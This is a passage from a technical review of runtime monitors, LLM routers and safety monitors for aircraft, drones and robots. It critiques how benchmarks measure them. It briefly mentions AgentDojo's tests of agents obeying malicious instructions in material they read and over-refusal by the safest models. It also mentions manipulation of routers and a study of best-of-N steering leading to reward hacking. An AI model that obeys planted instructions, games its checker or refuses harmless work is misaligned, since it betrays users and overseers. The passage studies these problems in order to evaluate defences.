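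Jaeger and colleagues also found problems in how researchers compare scores. Some methods change the classifier as well as the monitor, which changes the errors there are to catch. Suppose one system makes 100 errors and catches 60, while another makes 200 and catches 150. The second catches a larger share of its errors, 75% compared with 60%, but lets 50 through instead of 40. AURC avoids this problem by counting the errors that remain.

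Rounding can also distort benchmark results. The usual 32-bit format stores a probability of 0.99999999 as exactly 1, which ties that answer with more certain ones. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits improved how well the model's confidence (its highest probability) ranked right answers above wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. A new method can therefore appear to beat the model's confidence just because the researchers stored that confidence with too few digits.

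*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describe the model's confidence as hard to beat, but they do so in their reviews of earlier research, so they add little independent evidence. Researchers have built similar tests for medical images, including those in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022).

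### Adding information to confidence

A score that detects errors less well than the model's confidence can still improve detection when combined with it, if the two miss different errors. Shin and Kim (2026) tested this on large image classifiers in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They found that much of what feature-based scores measure is how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which the model's confidence already reflects. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC of a score used alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with the model's confidence, the same change added only about 0.2 points.

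Their monitor, CANARY, tries to keep only the information that confidence lacks:

1. Take the image's features and remove the 512 directions along which the training features vary most.
2. In what remains, measure the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class.
3. Calculate s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a greater distance.
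4. Calculate s_m, the share of correctly classified validation images on which the model was less confident.
5. Combine the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and reject the answer if S is too low.

With a weight w of 0.8, an answer with s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.02 scores −1.19, while one with s_m = 0.4 and s_r = 0.5 scores −0.87. The monitor rates the second answer as more trustworthy, even though the model's confidence in it was lower, because the first image's features are very unusual for its predicted class.

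CANARY matched or beat the model's highest predicted probability in 382 of 385 combinations of model and shifted test data, on a ranking measure that corrects for the model's accuracy. The largest loss of AUROC was 0.0002, but some of the gains were also very small. Two versions of the same network gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC, and the larger gain was for the version whose own confidence ranked errors less well. Gains were largest on natural photographs that differ from the training data.

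The earlier finding still holds, since feature-based scores did worse than confidence when used alone. This result adds that the combination helps most where confidence is weak.

### Monitors for any classifier

Some monitors need no access to a model's internal values. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SPROUT. It calculates up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure, including the highest probability the model assigns to any class and whether other classifiers agree with the model. A second model, trained on the errors of many classifiers, uses these measures to accept or reject each answer. The study covers 35 datasets and more than 20 classifiers, and tests the second model on datasets not used in its training.

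The best result comes from SDN20, a dataset of normal and malicious network traffic. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, misclassified 22.63% of the inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the predictions and left no errors, so almost every prediction it rejected was wrong. Rejecting the same share at random would have left errors on 17.5% of the inputs.

SPROUT checks logistic regression against several other classifiers trained on the same task. One of these is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is usually accurate on this kind of data. If XGBoost is nearly always right about this traffic, an operator could use it instead of logistic regression and reject nothing. A monitor that relies on better classifiers therefore has to be compared with the best of them used alone, as well as with the unmonitored model.

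SPROUT's other results were mixed. When AlexNet, an older image network, classified photographs of food, SPROUT reduced the share of images with an accepted error from 16.69% to 3.28%. Rejecting about 80% of images at random would produce the same fall, so this figure means little without the rejection rate. SPROUT caught almost all the errors on CIFAR-10 but only a small share on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. When it monitored TabNet, a neural network for tables of data, on another network-traffic dataset, SPROUT rejected about as many answers as the model got wrong, yet many errors remained, so it must have rejected many correct answers.

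The checks also made classification four to five times slower. Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only the faster measures when time is short, though this may catch fewer errors. For images, the most influential measure was agreement with other neural networks, which is one of the slowest to compute.

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) propose a broader procedure but report no new experiments. Engineers list the system's requirements, find the inputs and intermediate results that could violate them, and build a monitor for each. To test a correctness monitor, they suggest checking whether it flags artificially altered data as out-of-distribution (OOD). This test is easy to run, but Guérin and colleagues' results show that it is insufficient, because the runway OOD monitor would pass it perfectly on strong noise even though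 it did little better than chance at finding errors in ordinary images.

### How test choices flatter monitors

Choosing a monitor's settings on the test data makes it look better than it is, just as choosing a threshold on the calibration data does. For example, a useless monitor that rejects 20% of inputs at random will catch about 20 of 100 errors, but the best of 20 independent versions will typically catch about 27.

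A threshold can also work for one kind of shift and fail on another. For five of their six monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances errors caught against false alarms. This let them compare the monitors' scores separately from methods of choosing thresholds, which they did not study. A deployed monitor has no labelled errors from the conditions it will face, so its results will probably be worse than the benchmark's. Jaeger and colleagues note that researchers studying confidence scores often neglect the choice of threshold.

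Shin and Kim avoid this problem by using ordinary validation images to choose CANARY's weight and keeping it fixed for all the shifted images. This is closer to what an engineer can do before release.

As with the agent monitor described earlier, F1 can be high simply because most answers are wrong. If a model is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, a monitor that rejects every input gets an F1 of 2e/(1 + e). This is 0.90 on the runway images with strong noise and 0.34 on the ordinary images, where the box monitor gets 0.26. The box monitor is still more useful than rejecting everything, since it leaves the detector running on almost 90% of images.

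Artificial corruptions make detection look easier than it is when they change the properties that the monitor measures. The runway OOD monitor checks brightness, and one of the five corruptions changes it. Real conditions can be harder to detect. For example, low sun may dazzle the camera on only part of the runway and leave the image's average brightness almost unchanged.

Shin and Kim provide direct evidence that success on artificial corruptions may not carry over to natural photographs. A version of their score that compared each image with all training images worked well enough on artificial corruptions. But on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, combining this version with one network's confidence made the ranking worse than using confidence alone.

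### From known errors to actual use

Benchmarks can rank monitors fairly for a given model and set of conditions when researchers test every monitor on the same errors and at the same rejection rate. Guerin and colleagues warn that a method may perform differently with another model or in another application. They also warn that estimating how much a monitor improves safety and how much it reduces availability requires test data representative of actual use.

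A monitor's value depends heavily on how often an aircraft's camera would produce noisy images, which can't be determined from the runway test images. Suppose 10% of images have strong noise and the rest are like the ordinary test images. Without a monitor, the detector is wrong on 26.3% of all images. With the OOD monitor, it is wrong on 19.9% of the images the monitor accepts. If only one image in 1,000 is noisy, the monitor lowers the error rate from 20.3% to 19.9% but still rejects about 19% of all images. The benefit falls from 6.4 percentage points to 0.4, even though the monitor's measured performance on noisy images and on ordinary images hasn't changed.

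Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate on corrupted images is acceptable because such images are rare in practice, but they did not measure how rare. They also tested only on synthetic images, leaving out the dataset's real footage because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. The experiment therefore does not test the change from synthetic to real images.

The results also cannot be converted into a number of accidents avoided, because the count does not reflect how serious each error is. A box that overlaps the runway by slightly less than the required 0.7 counts the same as a box drawn around a motorway. An error three nautical miles from the runway also counts the same as one 150 metres away, where the pilot has only seconds to respond.

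## Benchmark experiments on model selection

To test a monitor, researchers need only one model's answers. To test a selector, they need every model's answer to every request, because the selector could send a request to any of them. They usually build the benchmark in these steps:

1. Run every model on every request and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Divide the requests into a training set and a test set.
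3. Train the selector on the training requests and the models' marks on them.
4. Give the selector each test request and look up the mark of the model it chooses.
5. Compare its total with those of the best fixed model and a perfect selector.

Step 1 is expensive, but it only has to happen once, because anyone can then test a new selector without running the models again. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) released more than 405,000 recorded results for this purpose in *RouterBench*. A hypothetical test set of five requests shows how the comparison works.

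| Test request | Model A | Model B | Model C | Selector's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | Right | Wrong | Wrong | A (right) |
| Computer program | Wrong | Right | Wrong | B (right) |
| Legal question | Right | Right | Wrong | B (right) |
| Medical question | Right | Wrong | Wrong | C (wrong) |
| Translation | Wrong | Wrong | Right | A (wrong) |

The selector is right on 60% of the five requests, which is better than the 40% average from choosing a model at random but no better than always using model A. A perfect selector would be right on all five.

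### LLMRouterBench

In *LLMRouterBench* (January 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten routers on about 390,000 results from 33 models and 21 datasets. The benchmark has two parts. One measures whether routing improves accuracy among 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters each, on 15 datasets that include mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. The other measures both accuracy and cost, on 10 datasets with 13 flagship models such as GPT-5. They trained the routers on a random 70% of the requests and tested them on the rest, repeating this for five random splits.

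Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, list the average accuracies from the small-model part.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| Best fixed model | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| Perfect selector | 91.6% |

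The best router gained 3.9 percentage points over the best fixed model, about 17% of the 23.6 points a perfect selector would have gained. RouterDC did worse than using one model for everything.

The four leading routers finished within two points of each other, although they differ greatly in complexity. MODEL-SAT has about 14 billion trainable parameters, while Avengers trains no neural network. Avengers sorts the training requests into 64 clusters of similar text, then sends each new request to a model that did well on the nearest cluster. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain comes from broad choices, such as sending mathematics to one model and code to another. A rule that chose the best model for each dataset, using no other information about the request, would have beaten all the routers.

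Routers performed poorly when few models had the right answer. For 410 test requests, 11.9% of the test set, at most three of the 20 models were right. The Avengers router found a right answer on 24.6% of these requests and EmbedLLM on 23.2%. Choosing a model at random would have succeeded on at most 15%.

Among the flagship models, the best fixed model was GPT-5. The top routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. These figures favor the routers, because the benchmark uses each router's best setting, chosen after all its settings were scored. An operator would have to pick a setting in advance, and Avengers-Pro, the strongest router in this comparison, had 101 of them. Several other routers did not beat GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was among the models it could choose.

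### Choosing the best fixed model in advance or in hindsight

LLMRouterBench chooses its best fixed model in hindsight, based on every model's performance on the requests used for scoring. The routers have to choose using only what they learned from the training requests, so the fixed model has an unfair advantage.

Luck is one reason the model with the best test score can look safer than it is. It can also make a monitor look better than it is when researchers choose the monitor's settings on the test data. Suppose 44 models each have a true harm rate of 10%, meaning the share of harmful requests to which they give a harmful answer, and their failures are independent. If each model answers the same 79 harmful requests, the average model gives about eight harmful answers, but the luckiest typically gives only three. Its measured harm rate is then 3.8%, so it would seem safer than a router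 with a true rate of 8%. On new requests, however, the lucky model's expected rate is still 10%.

The test requests may also differ from the training requests. A model might be very safe on questions about weapons and still reproduce copyrighted lyrics whenever someone asks. If the training requests are about weapons and the test requests are about copyright, someone choosing in advance could easily pick that model, while someone choosing in hindsight would avoid it.

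In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared the best fixed model on LLMRouterBench, chosen in hindsight, with one chosen from training data. With all 20 small models available, choosing in hindsight gave no advantage, either under random splits or when they kept whole datasets out of training.

### Harmful requests from unseen categories

*False Floors* (October 2026) tested a router on harmful requests and found that changing the comparator reversed the result. The paper uses recorded answers from HELM Safety, a public safety benchmark. Each of 44 models had answered 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Bhatti and Vaddina count an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it harmful. They divided the categories into five groups, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group, so the router was always tested on categories missing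 from its training data.

For each model i, the router uses the words of request x to estimate p_i(x), the chance that the model will give a harmful answer. It then blends this estimate with p̄_i, the average of the model's estimates over many requests:

s_i(x) = λ p_i(x) + (1 − λ) p̄_i.

The router sends each request to the model with the lowest s_i. Suppose model A has an estimated 2% chance of harm on one request and 12% on average, while model B has 6% and 8%. With λ = 1, the router uses only the estimates for that request and picks A. With λ = 0, it uses only the averages and picks B for every request. The researchers set λ using the training data.

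The table gives average harm rates by pool size. The figures for two, three and five models are averages over 200 randomly drawn pools.

| Models in the pool | Best fixed model, chosen in advance | Router | Best fixed model, chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.128 |
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.065 |
| 44 | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.000 |

With all 44 models, the router's harm rate was 0.031 lower than that of the model chosen in advance, but 0.082 higher than that of the model chosen in hindsight. For every test group, at least one model had given no harmful answers, and the model chosen in hindsight was one of these, so no router could achieve a lower harm rate, even with perfect predictions.

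Only the model chosen in advance is a baseline that a deployer could use in practice. Before release, a deployer can use results on known categories of request to pick one model or train a router. The hindsight comparator uses the safest model for a new category, which requires results that do not exist yet. The safest single model across all 393 requests still had a harm rate of 0.033, so the hindsight comparator must have used different models for different test groups.

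### Where the router's gain came from

A router can change the harm rate only on requests it moves away from the fixed model. On all other requests, the same model gives the same answer. The difference between the two harm rates is therefore

h_router − h_fixed = ρ × d,

where ρ is the share of requests moved and d is the average change in harm on those requests. Suppose a router moves 100 of 1,000 requests. The fixed model would have answered 30 of them harmfully, and the router's choices answer 20 harmfully. Then ρ = 0.1, d = −0.1 and the harm rate falls by 0.01. A router that moves few requests can make only a small difference, however well it chooses.

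With 44 models, the router used the model chosen in advance for every request in three of the five test groups. In the other two, it moved every request to a different model, and the harm rate fell by an average of 0.077. With the groups weighted equally, the share of requests moved (ρ) is 0.4, and the overall change in harm rate is 0.4 × (−0.077) = −0.031, which matches the table.

The training data gave λ = 0 in every round, so the router moved either all the requests in a group or none. This made it another way to pick one fixed model, using predicted harm instead of recorded harm. The improvement of 0.031 is therefore evidence about how to choose a single model and is not evidence for switching models between requests.

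The smaller pools gave a similar result. In 82% to 91% of cases, where a case is one pool tested on one group, the router used the model chosen in advance for every held-out request. The median gain was exactly zero at every pool size, and the averages in the table are above zero because of a few large gains. In a separate run with pools of two, the router moved no requests in 91.5% of 750 cases. In the other 8.5%, the harm rate fell by about 0.18 on average, which accounts for the entire average fall of 0.0155 across all cases.

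The router rarely switched because its predictions were weak. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.65 on unseen categories. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that, with 44 models and λ = 1, a router would need an AUROC of about 0.68 to match the model chosen in advance.

### When test requests resemble the training requests

The router did much better when Bhatti and Vaddina split the same requests at random, which meant every category could appear in training. The AUROC rose to 0.86. On average, the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight, by 0.015 to 0.036 depending on pool size. It sent requests to more than one model in at least 59% of pools, compared with 0.5% or fewer when whole categories were missing from training.

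A random split is a fair test when an operator's future requests will be of the same kinds as past ones. The router can learn which model is safest for each kind and recognise the kind from the wording. But operators also want safety controls to work on kinds of misuse that nobody has tried yet, and keeping whole categories out of training simulates this more closely.

The size of the hindsight advantage depends heavily on the data. With 44 models and unseen categories, it was 0.113 when an answer counted as harmful if either judge labeled it harmful, but only 0.012 using the GPT judge alone. For pairs of models, the advantage was 0.041 greater with unseen categories than with random splits, but only 0.011 greater when copyright requests were excluded. On six other safety datasets, the advantage for pairs of models was less than 0.008 when whole groups were missing from training.

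Selection also helps little when one model is already very safe. On AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions in the material they read, Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that a perfect selector choosing a model before the task began would lower the harm rate by at most about 0.02.

A model with a low harm rate can also refuse more harmless requests, which these comparisons do not measure. Of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. An operator comparing routers and fixed models therefore needs to measure wrongful refusals too.

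### How much of the gap is within reach

Sometimes no real selector can achieve the full gain of a perfect one, as in the earlier example of models that guess at random. Shihab and colleagues therefore distinguish three gains: that of a perfect selector, that of the best possible selector that can use only the request, and that of a trained router on new requests.

If nothing in the requests indicates which model will succeed, the second of these gains is zero, however large the first is.

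Shihab and colleagues tested eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,100 questions from ARC-Challenge (science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), GSM8K (arithmetic problems) and MMLU (academic knowledge). The baseline was the best fixed model for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best fixed model | Best router | Perfect selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
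| ARC-Challenge | 300 | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 300 | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

In total, the best router answered 22 more questions correctly than the fixed models, which is too few to prove a gain. Shihab and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals that allow for having picked the best of several models and routers after seeing the results. The intervals for the gain start at zero on all four benchmarks and end between 12 and 21 percentage points, so a large benefit is not ruled out either. The experiment does establish that a perfect selector would beat every router in this analysis, by at least 1 percentage point on ARC-Challenge and 17 on MMLU.

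Some of the perfect selector's advantage is probably luck. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests with four options. If eight models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 90% of the questions, which is close to the 91.3% for MMLU. Luck matters much less on GSM8K, where models must produce a number, yet the best router closed only 7.5% of the gap there. Better routers may be possible for such problems, but these results do not show how much of the gap they could close.

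*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, August 2026) gives another explanation in its title. The LLMRouterBench figures support it for the gains that routers make today. Choosing a model by dataset alone would gain 5.1 percentage points over the best fixed model, more than the best router's 3.9. The figures do not support it for the whole gap to a perfect selector, because knowing the dataset would close only 22% of that gap. Shihab and colleagues had already chosen the best model for each benchmark, so their router could exploit only differences within a task. An operator who can identify the task may therefore get most of today's benefit from a short written rule, without training a router.

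### Security-aware routing

A router trained to find the most accurate answer may choose badly when the right response is to refuse. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 models by the usefulness of their answers and by security, meaning how well they refused harmful requests or resisted malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security but ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth for security and fourth for usefulness.

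Their router, SCRouter, predicts a usefulness score U and a security score S for each model. A small classifier estimates w, the probability that the request is security-sensitive, and the router combines the scores as

Q = (1 − w)U + wS.

Suppose model A has U = 0.8 and S = 0.4, while model B has U = 0.5 and S = 0.9. For a suspicious request with w = 0.9, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.86, so the router selects B. For an ordinary request with w = 0.1, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.54, so it selects A. SCRouter also selects one of 12 answer-length limits and takes cost into account. A safe refusal can be short, so a low limit often saves money on harmful requests without making the answer worse.

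Zhang and colleagues score routers on a scale where random selection gets 0 and a perfect selector gets 100, averaged over a range of costs. On requests from familiar sources, SCRouter scored 60.9, compared with 48.0 for the best existing router. On security-sensitive requests alone, the scores were 72.0 and 39.1.

On requests from nine unseen sources, SCRouter's overall score fell to 48.1 and its security score to 47.3, partly because its classifier missed more security-sensitive requests. It recognised 99.6% of those from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from new ones, so the router treated about a quarter of the new security-sensitive requests as ordinary. Existing routers did worse. The one that had scored 39.1 on security fell to 0.3, and four others did worse than random selection.

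These are large gains over other routers, but the scale starts from random selection, not from the best fixed model. In LLMRouterBench, using the best fixed model for every request would cover 45% of the distance from random choice to a perfect selector, and the best router covered 54%. These percentages are not directly comparable with SCRouter's score, which also includes cost and comes from a benchmark with different models, but they show that a single model can score near 50 on this kind of scale. Zhang and colleagues report no score for the best fixed combination of model and length limit, so it is unclear how much of SCRouter's score an operator could get without a router.

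*SafeRoute* (2025) instead selects between a small and a large safety classifier for each request, and the chosen classifier judges whether the content is harmful. *SafeRoute* reports gains in efficiency and accuracy. An operator could use the large classifier for every request, and so needs to know how much computing the router saves by comparison and how many more harmful requests get through. Bhatti and Vaddina note that the study did not release its results for individual requests. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether the gains would hold with a different comparator or test split.

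### Why the results differ

Across the studies, a perfect selector would do far better than any router tested so far, except where one model is already nearly perfect. Much of the apparent conflict between their results on whether routers are useful comes from differences in how similar the test requests are to the training requests.

Random splits are the easiest test, and most of the leading routers in LLMRouterBench beat the best fixed model on them, as did the router in *False Floors*. Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by using new sources, but kept the same kinds of risk. For example, SCRouter was trained on toxic-language requests from one dataset and tested on those from another, so it could still use what it had learned about how each model handles toxic language. *False Floors* removed whole categories from training, and almost all the benefit of choosing a model for each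 request disappeared.

The two routers differ in more than the choice of test split. SCRouter has a separate classifier for security-sensitive requests, a different set of models and control over answer length, so it might do better than the *False Floors* router on entirely new categories. Testing both routers on the same categories, against a fixed model chosen using the same training data, would show whether it does.

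People can also manipulate a selector's choice of model, and benchmark results may not hold when they do. Conversations complicate testing further because one model's reply becomes part of the next request. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests routers in live sessions with a simulated user, where an early choice of model can change the questions that follow.

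## Simulation tests and operating records in aircraft and robots

When a system steers an aircraft, as in a conversation, one decision changes the next input. Suppose a camera system steers an aircraft along a runway for three minutes, using ten images a second, and is wrong on 5% of the 1,800 images. A benchmark of single images would give the same score however those 90 errors were ordered, but the order affects the aircraft's path. If the errors come one at a time and point in different directions, they may barely move the aircraft. If they come in a row and all point right, the aircraft steers wrongly for nine seconds and, at a sideways speed of half a metre per second, ends up 4.5 metres off course.

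An alarm also has to leave time to act. An aircraft that is 5 metres from the runway's edge and drifting towards it at half a metre per second will reach it in ten seconds. If stopping takes four seconds, the monitor must detect the drift within six. A monitor that takes eight seconds would be too late to keep the aircraft on the runway, even if it detects every drift. False alarms can be dangerous too, since an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of one that is landing. Researchers therefore need to measure the harm caused by unnecessary interventions as well as collisions and losses of control.

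### Taxiing with a neural network

Boeing developed an experimental taxiing system that uses a neural network to track the centreline of a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, generated runway scenarios to find conditions in which it failed, then used what they found to retrain the network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, added runtime protection to a taxiing network of this kind. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

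- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. This is the preferred estimate.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional image processing. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and can correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured acceleration, and is the last resort.

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. An acceleration reading that is wrong by 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

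The system continually uses the monitor with the highest confidence. It then commands normal speed, slow or halt based on the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps the system decide when the aircraft can resume.

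To provoke failures, Cofer's team trained one version of the network only on morning images and had it steer at 4 p.m. They trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were or how many stops were unnecessary, so the demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but not how often it does.

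They also don't compare the network with steering by GPS alone, which might work if the GPS estimate is good enough to overrule the network. Cofer questions whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself.

### NASA's centreline tests

He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, analysed a similar system in a flight simulator. A network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The researchers had two trained networks, one with a small bias when the aircraft was left of the line and the other with substantial errors when it was far to the right. The system still steered satisfactorily in complete runs with either network,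 because the controller tolerated their errors.

Light caused a much worse problem. One network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., and the system effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. He and Schumann counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline. They used the result to set a monitoring rule that allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., although performance began to drop after 2 p.m.

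They also used the simulations to write rules for a selector. The first network did better overall than the second, but it failed when there was dirt on certain parts of the camera lens. The second was less sensitive to dirt, so the selector switches to it when it detects dirt on one of those parts. If neither network meets the requirements, a verified fallback takes over. Another rule limits how often the system can switch, and a gradual handover avoids a jerk in the steering.

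Several rules trigger an alarm only after a delay, because reacting to every brief lapse would cause too many false alarms. For example, an aircraft that is already well to the right can point further right for up to ten seconds without triggering an alarm. At 5 metres per second and 5 degrees off course, it would move another 4.4 metres towards the edge in that time.

This rule has a more basic weakness: it relies on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the aircraft can roll towards the runway's edge without breaking the rule. Cofer's monitors avoid this by measuring the position independently of the network. Because He and Schumann report no comparison of runs with and without their monitor, its effect on runway departures is unknown.

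### Emergency landing by drone

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) tests the drone monitor described earlier on 70 city images taken from about 50 metres up. A neural network labels every pixel as road, building, tree or one of five other categories. A program then lists sites with no road, vehicle or building nearby, and ranks them. The monitor checks the highest-ranked site first and moves down the list until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is.

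The basic monitor runs the same network again, at full resolution, on a small area around the site. Processing the whole image this way would take about a minute. The researchers also tried adding an uncertainty rule, which rejects a site if the network cannot clearly rule out a dangerous category there, and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the check ten times.

They gave each site a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any site that contained a road, vehicle or building. On unaltered images, using the network to choose a site lowered the average hazard by 0.502 compared with opening the parachute on the spot. The table shows the effect of adding each monitor.

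| Monitor | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Further fall in hazard | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution check | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| Check + uncertainty rule | 89.6% | 18.7% | 0.122 | 2.5 s |
| Check + dropout | 81.6% | 10.7% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| Check + both | 91.2% | 20.9% | 0.132 | 36.4 s |

The uncertainty rule catches more unsafe sites but improves the final choice less, so an engineer who looked only at the share of errors caught would pick the worse monitor. The rule also rejects more safe sites, which can force the drone to use a worse site or the parachute. The effect was stronger when the researchers shifted some pixels to simulate a fault. The rule raised the share of unsafe sites rejected from 69.5% to 80.8%, but the fall in hazard shrank from 0.134 to 0.053.

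Dropout lowered the hazard by another 0.004 at most on unaltered images, and added 32 seconds. The hazard score does not include that delay, although Guerin and colleagues note that taking too long can increase the risk of a collision or power failure. They tested still images rather than flights, so the results do not show whether a damaged drone could reach the site, or whether a car might drive onto it in the meantime.

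### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

It is usually impossible to list the inputs on which a neural network is correct. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies an exception, in which the network only has to copy a finite table.

An aircraft collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It uses a table that gives a value for every possible instruction under each combination of positions, directions and other conditions, and it issues the instruction with the highest value. For the planned system, ACAS X, even a much reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can store an approximation of the table in less memory, but a wrong instruction could send the aircraft towards the other one.

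A Safety Net keeps the network and stores corrections for its errors:

1. Train the network on every point in the table. There is no separate test set, because the network only has to memorise these points.
2. Run the trained network on every point and compare its instruction with the table's.
3. Store each point where they differ, with the correct instruction, in a smaller table of exceptions.
4. In use, round the current situation to the nearest point.
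5. If that point is in the table of exceptions, use the stored instruction. Otherwise, use the network.

The exceptions table therefore acts as a perfect selector at these points. It corrects every error the network makes, so even a poor network would give a correct system, but the table would be larger and use more memory.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that gives turning instructions and one that tells the pilot to climb or descend.

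| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per decision | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |

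The times come from a desktop processor, not an aircraft computer. ACAS X needs about one decision per second, so hardware a thousand times slower would still be fast enough.

The memory result is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, but their test systems are much smaller. A Safety Net rounds each situation to a point and needs only one instruction for each point, so a plain table could do the same job with one byte per point. The table would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing and descending, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain table.

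Compression could matter more at full scale. They estimate that a complete turning system would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, too many for 512 MB even at one byte each. They did not build a Safety Net of that size but expect it to need considerably more memory than their test systems.

### What rounding leaves unproved

The guarantee covers only the points in the table, while a real aircraft can be anywhere between them. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. It would round a direction of 4 degrees to 0, and 5 degrees to 9. At a distance of 20,000 feet, a rounding error of 4.5 degrees misplaces the other aircraft by about 1,600 feet. The system will give the table's instruction for the rounded position, but nobody has proved that it is right for the actual position.

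The original systems instead blend the values of neighbouring points, so a Safety Net's output may differ between points from that of the system it is meant to copy. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that was proved to match its original over whole regions, but only for turning instructions, with both speeds fixed and the time to closest approach set to zero. They leave a similar proof for their own systems to future work.

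Agreement with the table also does not prove that its instructions prevent collisions, for example when a sensor is wrong or a pilot reacts late. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Safety proofs can also stop applying after release. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers proofs for a fixed set of obstacles, which can fail when a new obstacle appears. Its method repaired such proofs in tens of seconds on average. That may be fast enough for a lasting change to a mine's layout, but it is too slow when a pedestrian steps into the road.

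### Choosing among more actions

A robot handling objects near people faces too many situations for anyone to check them all beforehand. One alternative is for the robot's model to propose several actions and a checker to predict and score the result of each, so that the robot carries out the one with the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks, ten times each. The checker simulated each proposed action for five control steps and gave equal weight to safety and progress.

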